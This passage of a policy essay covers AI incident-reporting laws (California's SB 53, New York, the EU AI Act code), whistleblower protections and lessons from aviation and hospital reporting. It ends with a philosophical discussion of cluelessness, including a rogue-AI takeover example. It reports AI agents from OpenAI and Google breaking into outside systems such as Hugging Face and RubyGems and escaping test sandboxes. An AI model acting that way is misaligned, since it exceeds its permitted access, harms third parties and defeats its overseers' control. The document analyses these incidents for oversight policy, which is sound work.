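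New York uses the same four categories, so it would not require a report of the simple version either. The company would have to report the version with deception within 72 hours of knowing enough to reasonably believe that a critical safety incident had occurred.

In the EU, if the files held personal data about Europeans, copying them might break laws that protect fundamental rights, and the Code gives companies 15 days to report that. If the copying amounted to a serious cybersecurity breach, the deadline would be 5 days. The Act excludes testing before a model goes on the market, but the Code calls for companies to manage risks throughout a model's life, so lawyers could probably argue either way about whether these deadlines apply to an unreleased model. Ordinary data protection law might require a separate notice in any of the three places.

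If a thief copies the model's weights and nobody is hurt, the Code treats the theft as a serious cybersecurity breach, which must be reported within 5 days. In California and New York, the theft alone would not be a reportable incident, even if a foreign intelligence agency committed it. This gap is surprising, given how much effort RAND and others have put into preventing such thefts.

### The real case and California's response

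When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, California said that the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI had disclosed the attack anyway, and in August it asked the state to strengthen the law (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

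Governor Gavin Newsom, who had vetoed a tougher bill in 2024, ordered state agencies on September 18 to develop safety rules (Kuang, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). Two months later his administration published recommendations. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists wider incident reporting, mandatory independent testing, and powers to shut down a dangerous model or limit AI that designs its own successors. These proposals are not law, but Newsom has signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent organisations to assess AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a state register of AI auditors.

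The state is also suing OpenAI. Attorney General Rob Bonta says the attack was "entirely foreseeable" given the company's poor security, and accuses it of misleading the public about how unsafe its products are (Huo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*).

### Federal attempts to override state laws

State AI laws remained in place in early December 2026, but the White House had been trying to weaken them for a year. An executive order in December 2025 relied on Justice Department lawsuits against states and cuts to their federal broadband funding. The privacy group EPIC argues that no president or agency can erase a state law, and has contested every federal attempt since the order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

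Congress has more power to do this, because a valid federal statute can override state law. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft from June by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. Democrats will control both chambers from January. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) doesn't expect Democratic control to end the patchwork of state laws, but thinks it could lead to a federal standard.

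The effect of an override would depend on what replaced the state laws. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) warns against copying California's law, because SB 53 gives the state no systematic way to check whether companies comply. A weak federal law that also stopped states from passing stricter ones could leave the public with less protection than it has now. The White House's alternative is a self-regulatory safety framework, which companies were starting to adopt in early October (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*).

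A national standard for incident reports is also possible without overriding the state laws. Both laws let state officials accept a federal reporting standard that is at least about as strict as their own. Companies could then follow the federal rules instead, though they would still have to send New York copies of the reports.

### Whistleblowers

If a company leaves something out of a report, the authorities may learn about it only from an employee. SB 53 bars developers from punishing certain staff who report a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. These staff can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, or people inside the company with the power to act. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and normally inform officers and directors of reports every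 quarter.

Once an employee shows that their report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. This protection is strong, but it covers only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments had narrowed who was eligible.

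Other staff still have California's general whistleblower protection, but it mainly covers reports of violations of the law, not of dangers that are legal. If the engineer who noticed the copied files worked on products rather than safety, and the company had broken no law, the engineer would have little protection when reporting the matter to the state. Even a member of the safety team would need reasonable grounds to think that the company's activities posed a danger on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage to be protected. New York's revised act has no whistleblower section.

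The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would fill much of this gap. The bill, which Republican senator Chuck Grassley introduced with support from both parties, would protect people who tell a suitable government agency about substantial and specific dangers to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. It had not become law when Winter and Bullock recommended it in April 2026. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

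EU whistleblower protections have covered violations of the AI Act since August 2026. They generally don't cover reports of dangers that involve no violation of EU law, so an engineer who reports such a danger could also be unprotected there.

### Is the burden really negligible?

Supporters say these duties place almost no burden on companies. Their favourite example is a rule the Commerce Department proposed under President Biden, which would have required companies building the most advanced models to report their safety test results and how they protected model weights. Winter and Bullock estimate that about five companies would each have had to send one email every few months. OpenAI and Anthropic suggested changes, but none of the affected companies objected to the basic idea. The government abandoned the rule after President Trump revoked the order it was based on.

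Running the tests and having lawyers check the summary takes more work than emailing it. The leading companies already do most of this work, so the extra cost to them is probably small. California would require about nine routine documents a year from a large developer that releases four models a year: four model reports, four internal-use summaries and a review of its framework. The developer can include the model reports in the technical documentation it publishes anyway.

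The claim is less convincing for the EU's Code, which calls for much more detail, and for the independent testing that California now proposes. Winter and Bullock themselves describe audits as somewhat more burdensome and warn that conflicting state laws could become expensive. New York reduced that problem by copying California's definitions, but a company that operates in both states and the EU must still check each incident against two definitions and several deadlines.

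## Whether reports and disclosures reduce risk

Even if the new laws cost companies little, they make AI safer only if somebody learns from what companies disclose. Someone has to notice a problem, report it and work out its cause, and then developers have to change what they do. Aviation, medicine and data security have had reporting systems for years, and their records suggest where this process tends to fail.

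### Aviation, hospitals and data breaches

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood when they could safely descend. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly survived the same mistake on the same approach. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's pilots.

The US government set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976 to spread such warnings. Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics report to NASA, which has no power to punish them and removes their names before sharing the reports. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days normally escapes a fine or suspension, although the aviation regulator can still record the violation. This immunity doesn't cover crimes or accidents, or anyone found to have broken the rules in the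 previous five years.

NASA has received more than two million reports. Flying became much safer over the same decades, but aircraft and training also improved, so it is hard to say how much the reports contributed. Since people choose whether to report, the number of reports also doesn't measure how common a hazard is.

Hospitals provide better evidence of what goes unreported. For *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), the inspector general of the US health department had reviewers look for harm in the records of a sample of Medicare patients, then checked what the hospitals had done about each case.

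| Stage | Events | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Patient harmed | 293 | |
| Staff reported it | 40 | 14% |
| Hospital investigated | 28 | 70% |
| Hospital changed a policy or practice | 5 | 18% |

Fewer than 2% of the harmful events led to any change. Staff had not thought of most of the unreported events as something to report. If they had reported every event and hospitals had handled the extra reports the same way, there would have been about 37 changes. If reporting had not improved but every investigation had led to a change, there would have been 28. Neither figure is a sensible target, because not every event called for a change, but hospitals clearly had a lot to gain from using reports better as well as collecting more of them. In a 2025 follow-up, the inspector general found that hospitals were still missing about half of harmful events.

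Breach-notification laws make companies tell people when someone may have stolen their data. American states adopted these laws at different times, so Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti could compare them in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (2011). They found that the laws cut identity theft caused by breaches by about 6% on average. The effect is modest, and they measured it from consumers' complaints, which a notification law may itself increase. But no such reduction in harm has been measured for either of the other two systems. People who receive these notices can also protect themselves, for example by watching their bank accounts, without waiting for a regulator to act.

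### What companies reported in 2026

The AI incidents of 2026 mostly became public without the help of a reporting law. The table combines accounts from *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), Mission Local, and Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*.

| What the AI agents did | How outsiders found out | How late |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July | Hugging Face noticed and published | OpenAI came forward five days after that |
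| OpenAI's agents targeted RubyGems, a software registry, in May | Independent researchers published their findings | About four months |
| OpenAI's agents took over a German-language website in May | Reuters reported it | About four months |
| An OpenAI agent entered non-public parts of Australia's Medicare statistics portal in June | OpenAI emailed a general government inbox | A month after OpenAI discovered it |
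| Google's Gemini broke into three companies during an outside lab's test | *The Wall Street Journal* asked Google for comment | Nearly two months |

OpenAI disputes part of the RubyGems case. It says its agents did harmless tasks and collected public information there, and that it could not confirm they had looked for security flaws to exploit. It has apologised to Australia for waiting until it had completed its internal investigation.

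Nobody outside the California government can yet count the reports filed with the state, because its first annual overview isn't due until 2027. The state did not consider the Hugging Face attack reportable. At an August 10 hearing on the attack, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. Fischer and Presta conclude that none of the known break-ins has clearly met the state's reporting threshold.

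The European record is slightly better. OpenAI told the AI Office about Hugging Face but, according to Euractiv, filed no report on RubyGems or the German-language website, possibly because it interprets the duty to report narrowly. The AI Office found the Hugging Face report insufficient and opened an investigation. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the office is also investigating Anthropic. The Commission was still questioning both companies in late November, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

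Lawyers disagree about whether the EU AI Act required OpenAI to report the attack. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, thinks it probably falls outside the Act, which exempts testing before a model goes on the market. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that this incident was reportable but future ones may not be. MLex (2026) points out that the exemption doesn't cover real-world testing, and that nobody knows how this applies when a model escapes from a closed test. Treating an attack on another company's working servers as laboratory research would be odd, but a company with five days to decide what to do shouldn't have to guess how a court would see it.

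Detection and investigation also fell short. Anthropic didn't discover its January break-in until August. Mission Local notes that when OpenAI let outsiders investigate, they could examine only 18 days of activity, although the company had seen warning signs in May. A California incident report needs little more than the date, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use, so officials could receive one without learning the cause.

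Still, disclosure changed what companies do. OpenAI halted some of its work for two weeks and tightened its monitoring, according to OECD's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face* (2026). It later adopted an internal framework for reporting misbehaviour sooner. More importantly, its disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records and find break-ins it had missed. This is the best evidence so far that one AI company's report can reduce risk at another. But these events began when a victim happened to notice the attack, and two of Anthropic's victims had noticed nothing.

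### Did companies promise less once the law applied?

Because SB 53 holds a developer to a safety framework that it writes itself, a company can reduce its legal risk by promising less.

An early dispute gave companies a reason to keep their safety frameworks vague. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law with its GPT-5.3-Codex model (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI's framework called for special safeguards against deception and sabotage in any model with high cybersecurity risk, and the group said OpenAI had released the model without them. OpenAI called the wording ambiguous and said the safeguards were meant for models that could also work independently for long periods. Whoever was right, a lawyer at another company would probably conclude that a vaguer framework carries less legal risk.

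The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, found in a safety index that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if they came close to certain danger thresholds, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Anthropic dropped its unilateral pause commitment in February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 took effect.

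There are good reasons to doubt that the law caused this, despite the timing. The maximum fine of $1 million is trivial compared with the cost of pausing. Anthropic's stated reason was that stopping alone would achieve little while competitors carried on, which would have applied equally without SB 53. The loosening also began earlier. Mengesha's *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* notes that Anthropic had already allowed itself to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without them. OpenAI adopted a similar clause in April 2025, five months before California's governor signed SB 53.

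A better test would compare frameworks clause by clause, before and after the law, at companies it covers and companies it doesn't. The law covers all four companies above, so this test would need to include others.

Anthropic's new policy also introduced the regular risk reports that METR has since reviewed and criticised. Anthropic now gives the public more information but a weaker promise about what it will do. Disclosure alone can't stop a training run, but this may be a good exchange if outsiders can use the information to press for better safeguards.

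### Fear of liability

A company that reports an incident may face bad publicity, an investigation and lawsuits. Call the total cost R. If it hides the incident, there is a chance x that outsiders find out, at a cost of H. A company that cares only about cost will report if

R < x × H.

If a hidden problem has a 10% chance of being discovered, reporting it is in a developer's interest only if getting caught would be more than ten times as damaging to the developer as reporting. Whistleblowers and audits raise the chance of discovery, and penalties increase the damage from getting caught.

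Higher penalties for hiding an incident can also backfire by discouraging companies from looking for incidents. California's 15-day reporting period starts only when the developer discovers the incident. A company that expects trouble from what it finds might search its test records less carefully, and many of the incidents of 2026 came to light only because someone searched old records. To avoid discouraging these searches, a law would have to require reasonable monitoring as well as honest reports.

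Aviation's approach was to lower R. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that, under the Commission's reporting template, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. That helps a little, but the facts in the report could still hurt the company. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* therefore suggests shielding companies from liability that arises from taking part, while penalising negligent or deliberate misreporting. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* recommends piloting such a safe harbour.

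The comparison with pilots has limits. A pilot has a strong personal reason not to crash and little to gain from gaming the rules, but a large company with good lawyers could report every careless act to make itself immune. The protection should probably cover only regulatory fines for mistakes the company reports promptly and leave victims free to sue.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Reports also depend on employees who feel free to talk. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" but did not give details.

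The researchers give a different account. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, the evaluators it had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack, even though talking to METR was his job. Balesni was working with other companies to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety above its near-term interests.

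Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing what the researchers shared and which rules applied. A company needs to protect some information, and a safety researcher could break a reasonable rule with good intentions. But colleagues who also can't judge the case may decide it is safest to tell an evaluator as little as possible. The three feared that OpenAI's statements about their dismissal had already had this effect.

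California's whistleblower rules probably would not have protected the conversations with METR, because they cover reports to public authorities and certain people inside the company, and METR is a private nonprofit. An agreement like the one METR has with Anthropic, which lets employees share confidential information with investigators, would have made it clearer to both sides what employees could share.

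### Secrecy and paperwork

Criminals could learn from a detailed report which attack works, and rivals could learn how a system is built. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) explains that California exempts incident reports from public-records requests, although officials may pass them to the governor, the legislature, the federal government and other state agencies. The state's annual overview must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, according to the law's text as published by Counsel Stack.

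These rules deal with most of the danger if the agencies can keep the reports secure. But other developers learn nothing from a confidential file, just as TWA's pilots learned nothing from United's warning. The Frontier Model Forum's members have agreed to share threats and vulnerabilities among themselves, but Future of Life Institute (2025) found it unclear how they use the agreement in practice. A regulator could instead remove the identifying details, as NASA does, and send every developer a short description of the failure once the affected companies have fixed the flaw.

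It is harder to check whether paperwork will replace safety work, since companies don't publish how their safety staff spend their time. Nine or so routine documents a year are unlikely to displace much safety work at a large developer. Incident reports could become a burden if the rules are badly written. For example, about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents found the shared message board, and a law would have to specify whether that requires one report or 1,200.

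### Do weak laws block stronger ones?

In 2024 Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill by Scott Wiener, the state senator who later wrote SB 53. It would have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut models down. Newsom warned in his veto message that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". Wiener told Mission Local that the bill would have covered the Hugging Face attack, and a former OpenAI employee estimated it would have brought state AI policy forward by about two years.

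SB 53 didn't cause the loss of the earlier bill, which was vetoed a year before SB 53 passed. The realistic alternative in 2025 was probably no law. SB 53 also doesn't seem to have satisfied California's politicians. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reported that after the attack the governor's administration proposed stricter rules, and that even OpenAI, which had opposed the law, wanted a stronger version. The attack did more to prompt these calls than the law did, but the law gave critics a specific gap to point to.

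The more serious side effect may be that states copy one another's laws. New York and Illinois have both passed laws that start in 2027 and, according to Fischer and Presta, use essentially California's definition of an incident, so three states may now have to correct it.

The Reason Foundation argues in *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* that SB 53's narrowness is a strength, because disclosure leaves companies free to experiment while lawmakers gather information for better rules. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, also describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence, but says California must still ensure that companies report enough about serious incidents. The law can't inform later rules if it misses the incidents those rules are meant to prevent, and it missed the best-known ones in its first year.

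State laws give companies an argument for a single federal rule that overrides them. SB 53 may have added to the pressure for an override, but the campaign for one began before Newsom signed the law. Almost three months earlier, in July 2025, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill.

### Panic and unread reports

An alarming report could also make a government overreact. The closest example is the three-day rush to restrict Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, though it followed a finding about safeguards, not an incident report. After the much more serious Hugging Face attack, officials responded mostly with hearings, investigations and a lawsuit. But one attack is too few to show that governments will respond calmly to the next, especially if it kills someone.

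Agreed categories would help officials judge how bad an incident is. Mengesha cites the International Atomic Energy Agency's standard classification of nuclear incidents, which lets countries interpret an event quickly without arguing about terms during a crisis. Mengesha concedes that AI incidents are harder to classify, since a single failure can spread from computer networks into other areas, such as laboratory safety.

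The opposite problem is that nobody responds. A hypothetical office can investigate 50 reports a year. It would receive 40 reports under a narrow rule, 10 of them serious, and 1,000 under a broad rule, 40 of them serious.

| Rule | How the office chooses | Serious incidents investigated |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | It investigates every report | 10 |
| Broad | At random | 2, on average |
| Broad | Screening picks out half of the serious ones | 20 |

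The broad rule covers four times as many serious incidents as the narrow one, but it does worse unless screening picks out more than a quarter of them. Mengesha argues that false alarms also erode the credibility of warnings and create pressure to relax standards.

More analysts would solve only part of this, because companies and governments also have to act together. Mengesha cites experiments based on climate cooperation, in which people who wanted to cooperate still stopped contributing to a shared defence when they didn't know the threshold for catastrophe. AI developers have internal triggers for stricter safeguards but don't know what other developers would do in an emergency.

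Mengesha proposes a public registry of response plans. A public authority would publish scenarios, and developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they would commit. They might also put up money that they would forfeit if they failed to act. Without this money, the plans could become as vague as the safety frameworks. Mengesha acknowledges that companies benefit from ambiguity when they bargain with regulators and competitors.

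### Design choices that change the sign

GovAI wants reporting laws to cover near misses and anything a model does in training, testing or internal use. Such laws would cover most of the incidents of 2026. But this is the broad rule in the table above, and a state that adopted it without hiring people to screen the reports could learn less than it does now. A state could start with cases in which a model reached an outside system without permission, which are serious enough to matter and, for now, probably rare enough to investigate.

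Immunity can also reverse the effect of a law. Immunity that depends on prompt, honest reporting encourages companies to look for problems, but if it covers deliberate risks, it reduces the penalty for taking them. A law that requires companies to follow their published frameworks also needs to set a minimum standard for those frameworks, because otherwise the company with the most careful framework takes on the most legal risk.

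A law also needs someone other than the developer to find the cause of the worst incidents. GovAI recommends independent investigations and rules on which data companies must preserve for them. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposes a permanent agency to carry them out. It would also let members of the public file reports, which might have brought the RubyGems case to officials sooner. The agency could ask each developer a few months later what it had changed, since hospitals made no changes after 23 of the 28 events they investigated.

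## Whether unforeseen effects undermine every claim of robustness

An action's unforeseen effects may be larger than all the backfire risks its critics have described combined, and nobody knows in advance whether those effects will be good or bad. AI safety has had such surprises before. Habryka, for example, concluded that the safety community had helped to create three of the companies now building AI. If more surprises are coming, it may be a mistake to call any action robustly positive.

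### Simple and complex cluelessness

Philosophers call this problem cluelessness. Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), argues that it is harmless in some cases and possibly serious in others.

Suppose you help an old lady across the road. This delays you, her and several passers-by, which changes who meets whom and, before long, which children people conceive. Those children will have children of their own, so these effects will probably matter far more than the help did. The indirect effects are also unlikely to cancel out. If an action has 10,000 independent effects, each worth +1 or −1 with equal probability, the total will be about 80 away from zero on average.

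For every story in which helping the old lady leads to a dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible one in which walking past her does. Greaves concludes that we should give both stories the same probability. In such cases, known as simple cluelessness, the unknown effects add nothing to the expected value of either option, so the choice depends only on the benefit to the old lady.

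In complex cluelessness, there are specific reasons to expect both large indirect benefits and large indirect harms, but no clear way to weigh them. Greaves's example is a charity that distributes malaria nets. Saving children's lives affects the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad. These arguments aren't symmetric, so we can't assume they cancel out.

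Model security strong enough to stop state attackers is also a complex case. It may make a race less intense by lengthening the leader's lead, or more intense by raising the stakes.

Greaves was unsure how much complex cluelessness matters. A person choosing a job or a government setting taxes also has conflicting reasons that no formula can weigh, and most people accept that they have to use their judgment.

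### DiGiovanni's argument from unawareness

DiGiovanni, who wrote about outcome and implementation robustness, thinks that the problem is much worse for anyone who cares about all consequences equally. The argument starts from unawareness, which means being unable even to list some of the possible consequences of an action. DiGiovanni's *Cluelessness* (2026), which shares its title with Greaves's paper, restates it. In outline:

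1. Someone who is impartial between everyone affected, at any time or place, has a reason to prefer an action only if its total consequences seem better in expectation.
2. Nobody can list all the outcomes that matter. Even the listed ones are vague, since "a misaligned AI takes over" covers a huge variety of futures.
3. Nobody can put a precise value on the unlisted or vague outcomes without making an arbitrary choice. The most anyone can honestly give is a range of expected values.
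4. One action is better than another only if it comes out ahead on every reasonable way of filling in the missing values. For any two real strategies, each comes out ahead on some of them.
5. The comparison is therefore indeterminate, and impartial concern for all consequences doesn't favour any strategy, even over doing nothing.

The test in step 4 is close to what philosophers call the maximality rule. Mogensen had already argued in *Maximal cluelessness* (2019) that this rule conflicts with many of the priorities of effective altruists, people who try to do as much good as they can with limited resources.

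An indeterminate comparison differs from a tie because a small bonus to one option would break a tie but may not settle an indeterminate comparison. DiGiovanni doesn't conclude that nothing matters, because honesty and compassion can still guide people who are clueless about total consequences. DiGiovanni also thinks everyday choices are different because people understand the systems involved and have a long record of choosing well.

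DiGiovanni applies the argument to research on AI control, using figures described as wild guesses. In one version, the research lowers the probability that a rogue AI takes over and settles space by 2 percentage points. One of those points goes to a future shaped by benevolent people, 0.1 to one shaped by malevolent people, and 0.9 to everything else. The rogue AI's future is worth 0.7, the malevolent one −0.2, everything else 0, and the benevolent one v. The research then changes expected value by

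0.01v − 0.02 × 0.7 − 0.001 × 0.2 = 0.01v − 0.0142.

The research does good if v is above 1.42 and harm if v is below that, and DiGiovanni considers anything from 0.2 to 2 reasonable. Many people would reject the 0.7. If a rogue AI's future is worth nothing, the research does good whenever v is above 0.02. In this version, whether the research does good or harm depends mostly on how one values futures that nobody can picture. In other versions, the research itself makes a takeover more likely.

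### An unlisted effect between −10 and +10

Suppose a policy has a known effect worth +2 and one unforeseen effect. If the unforeseen effect is equally likely to be worth −10 or +10, it adds nothing on average, and the policy's expected value is +2. If instead nobody can justify any such probabilities, and every expected value from −10 to +10 is equally defensible for the unforeseen effect, the policy's expected value could be anywhere from −8 to +12, so its sign is undetermined.

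The middle of the range is +2 again, but that figure depends on the ends of the range, which are guesses too. If −14 to +8 is an equally reasonable range for the unlisted effect, the middle of the total is −1.

Tremlett and Aldred (2026), in *Announcing*, opened an essay competition to critics of the argument. One commenter on the competition was happy to count genuine unknowns as zero until he learned something about them. DiGiovanni replies that each discovery also changes what one should expect from the remaining unknowns. Finding a new way an intervention could backfire might mean that many more remain to be found, or that critics have now found the worst one, and there is no reason to think these possibilities balance exactly.

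To show that the policy is positive, one would have to show that the unlisted effect has an expected value above −2. A small pilot that officials can stop early might narrow the range of that value to between −1 and +1, which would put the total between +1 and +3. A range of −3 to +3 would not be enough. Evidence from similar policies could also raise the lower end of the range.

It can be easier to compare two versions of a policy than to judge whether the policy does good overall. If both versions have the same unlisted effect u, it doesn't affect which is better, because 3 + u is greater than 2 + u whatever u is. One might therefore conclude that an incident-reporting law works better with analysts to read the reports, without knowing whether such laws do good overall. The two versions could have different unlisted effects, but the difference should usually be smaller than the effects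 themselves.

Knowing of no reason to expect harm is also different from knowing that an action is good. When Watney sees "essentially no downside" to a well-run testing center, he means that he looked for serious harms and found none. As with a negative capability test, the strength of that evidence depends on how good the search was. Years of criticism without a fatal objection are some evidence for a policy, but nobody knows what share of fatal flaws critics find.

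### How wide is the range?

Greaves and MacAskill, in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), accept that nobody can know what the far future will be like, but they think reasonable estimates vary too little to undermine the case for trying to improve it. They assume, conservatively, that there is a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe at least as bad as extinction over the next century, and that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would prevent it in 1% of the cases where it would otherwise happen. Each $100 would then lower the probability of catastrophe by one in a trillion. Even on their most restricted estimate of how many people will ever live, that is as good as saving 100 lives. They don't think any reasonable set of probabilities would yield a figure as low as 0.001 lives.

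DiGiovanni answers that they greatly underestimate how easily such work can backfire. A figure of 0.001 is tiny but positive, and the dispute is about whether reasonable estimates go below zero. If it is also reasonable to think the money would raise the risk by as much as they think it would lower it, estimates range from −100 to +100 lives. Assuming a larger future then widens that range but doesn't settle whether the effect is positive or negative.

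If Greaves and MacAskill are right, any candidate that lowers the risk of an AI catastrophe in expectation is worth spending a lot of money on, even if the reduction is very small. But they estimate the effect of carefully targeted spending, and can't show that a particular law or training programme is well targeted.

They also suggest paying for research, or saving the money until a better option appears. This would be a reason to fund forecasting and strategic analysis even if every direct intervention looked doubtful. DiGiovanni objects that both options have side effects too. Saving may leave urgent work unfunded, and research can steer people towards a worse intervention than they would otherwise have chosen.

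### Does planning beat not planning?

An AI safety researcher gave a simpler reply in a forum discussion, using the example of two equally skilled teams who receive the rules of a complicated new board game an hour before they play. One team studies the rules while the other watches television. The researcher would bet on the first team, even though it has had no feedback and may come up with some bad ideas. In the same way, someone who works out what happens if a cosmic ray corrupts an AI system's memory should do better than someone who never considers it.

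This argument is more convincing for preparation than for intervention. In a game, both teams know what counts as winning and studying the rules doesn't change them, but publishing a plan for AI can change what rivals and governments do. DiGiovanni also doubts that people's judgments about the total effects of their actions are better than chance. Good forecasters have a track record on wars and elections, but nobody has a track record on civilisations run by AI, and bias could push those judgments in the wrong direction.

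The reply gives some support to forecasting and to working out which dangers to test for. That support does not extend to running the tests, as Hugging Face's experience shows. The reply gives less support to laws and recruitment drives, which change what other people do. The researcher would not have been surprised if governance proposals had serious downsides much more often than technical research, and recommended examining each project's particular risks.

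### Setting aside what nobody can weigh

In *Bracketing Cluelessness*, Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025) propose bracketing, which means setting aside the effects one is clueless about and deciding based on the rest. In their example, a donor can pay for malaria nets, worth 10 to one child, or grant a wish worth 1 to a critically ill child. Future generations lose 100 if resources run out and gain 50 if they don't. The chance of running out is 30% if the donor grants the wish, but could be anything from 30% to 80% if the donor buys nets.

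| Donation | Child protected by nets | Child granted a wish | Future generations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nets | 10 | 0 | −70 to 5 | −60 to 15 |
| Wish | 0 | 1 | 5 | 6 |

The totals don't determine which donation is better. Without future generations, the nets win by 10 to 1.

Bracketing has two versions. The bottom-up version leaves out each beneficiary for whom the comparison is indeterminate and adds up the rest. The top-down version looks for the largest groups of beneficiaries for whom the comparison is determinate. Kollin and colleagues prefer the top-down version because the bottom-up one can favour an option that is worse however the world turns out. Both versions can rank A above B, B above C and C above A, which could lead someone to give up value for nothing over a series of choices. The paper adds a rule that prevents this loss.

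DiGiovanni co-wrote the paper but had earlier worried that the result depends on how one groups the effects. A donor could count only the children saved by nets, or only one very good future that the donation makes less likely. *Bottom-Up Bracketing* (Impartial Partially, 2026) avoids this problem by grouping effects by person, since altruists ultimately care about people. DiGiovanni likes the approach but doubts it will guide many decisions, because nets also seem good for some people in the far future and bad for others.

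Kollin and colleagues conclude that bracketing favours near-term causes. It would favour candidates with traceable benefits for people alive now, such as keeping hacking tools from criminals or telling companies about break-ins while they can still protect themselves, over training researchers for the sake of distant generations. A commenter on *Bracketing cluelessness*, a forum post about the paper, expects that AI risk work would then struggle to compete with the best animal welfare projects, and adds that even the nearer effects may be too unfamiliar to compare.

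### Claiming only to prevent catastrophe this century

One can also defend an action solely as a way to lower the chance of a catastrophe this century. People alive today have an interest in that, so there is little doubt that the goal is good. This narrower defense also removes the 0.7 from DiGiovanni's example, because people alive today would presumably get little from a universe run by a rogue AI.

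The benefits are much smaller if future generations are not counted. *A case against strong longtermism* mentions Lifland's argument that reducing existential risk (extinction or a comparably permanent disaster) would then not be much more cost-effective than the best near-term charities. Greaves and MacAskill's figures allow a rough check. If $100 lowers the risk of extinction by one in a trillion, it saves an expected 0.008 of the 8 billion lives at stake, compared with their estimate of 0.025 lives for top charities. If the risk is 5%, the median answer in a survey of AI researchers that they cite, $100 saves 0.4 lives, 16 times the charities' figure. But they were writing when the field had far less money, so another billion dollars would probably achieve less today.

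DiGiovanni replies that a short period can still be unfamiliar if it includes the arrival of superintelligence, which nobody has experience steering. This seems right, but the remaining doubts are mostly about whether an action works as intended, and evidence on that can accumulate. The narrower claim suits protection against criminals well, since it doesn't depend on what the year 3000 will be like. It doesn't help the case for security against states, because the known arguments about racing conflict even over ten years.

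### Carrying on regardless

Some readers think the argument shouldn't change anyone's behaviour. They reason that if it is wrong, people should do what looked best before, and if it is right, no alternative is better, so people may as well carry on. DiGiovanni objects that this treats an indeterminate value as zero, and that people may have other reasons to do something else, such as duties to those close to them. Carrying on would be compatible with all six candidates, but it wouldn't show that any of them is good.

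The competition drew 76 essays in August 2026. According to Aldred's *Results* (2026), the essays did not significantly change the judges' minds, and no one won the prize of up to $50,000 for a decisive answer. However, the three judges were hardly neutral. They were DiGiovanni, Mogensen and Jesse Clifton, a co-author of the paper on bracketing.

Magnus Vinding, who shared second place, objected that one dissenting estimate should not be enough to turn a clear preference into no preference. He proposed measuring the strength of a preference, for instance by dividing the difference between the midpoints of two ranges by the sum of their half-widths. The policy worth between −8 and +12 scores 2/10 = 0.2 when compared with doing nothing. A score above 1 would mean that every estimate favours the policy.

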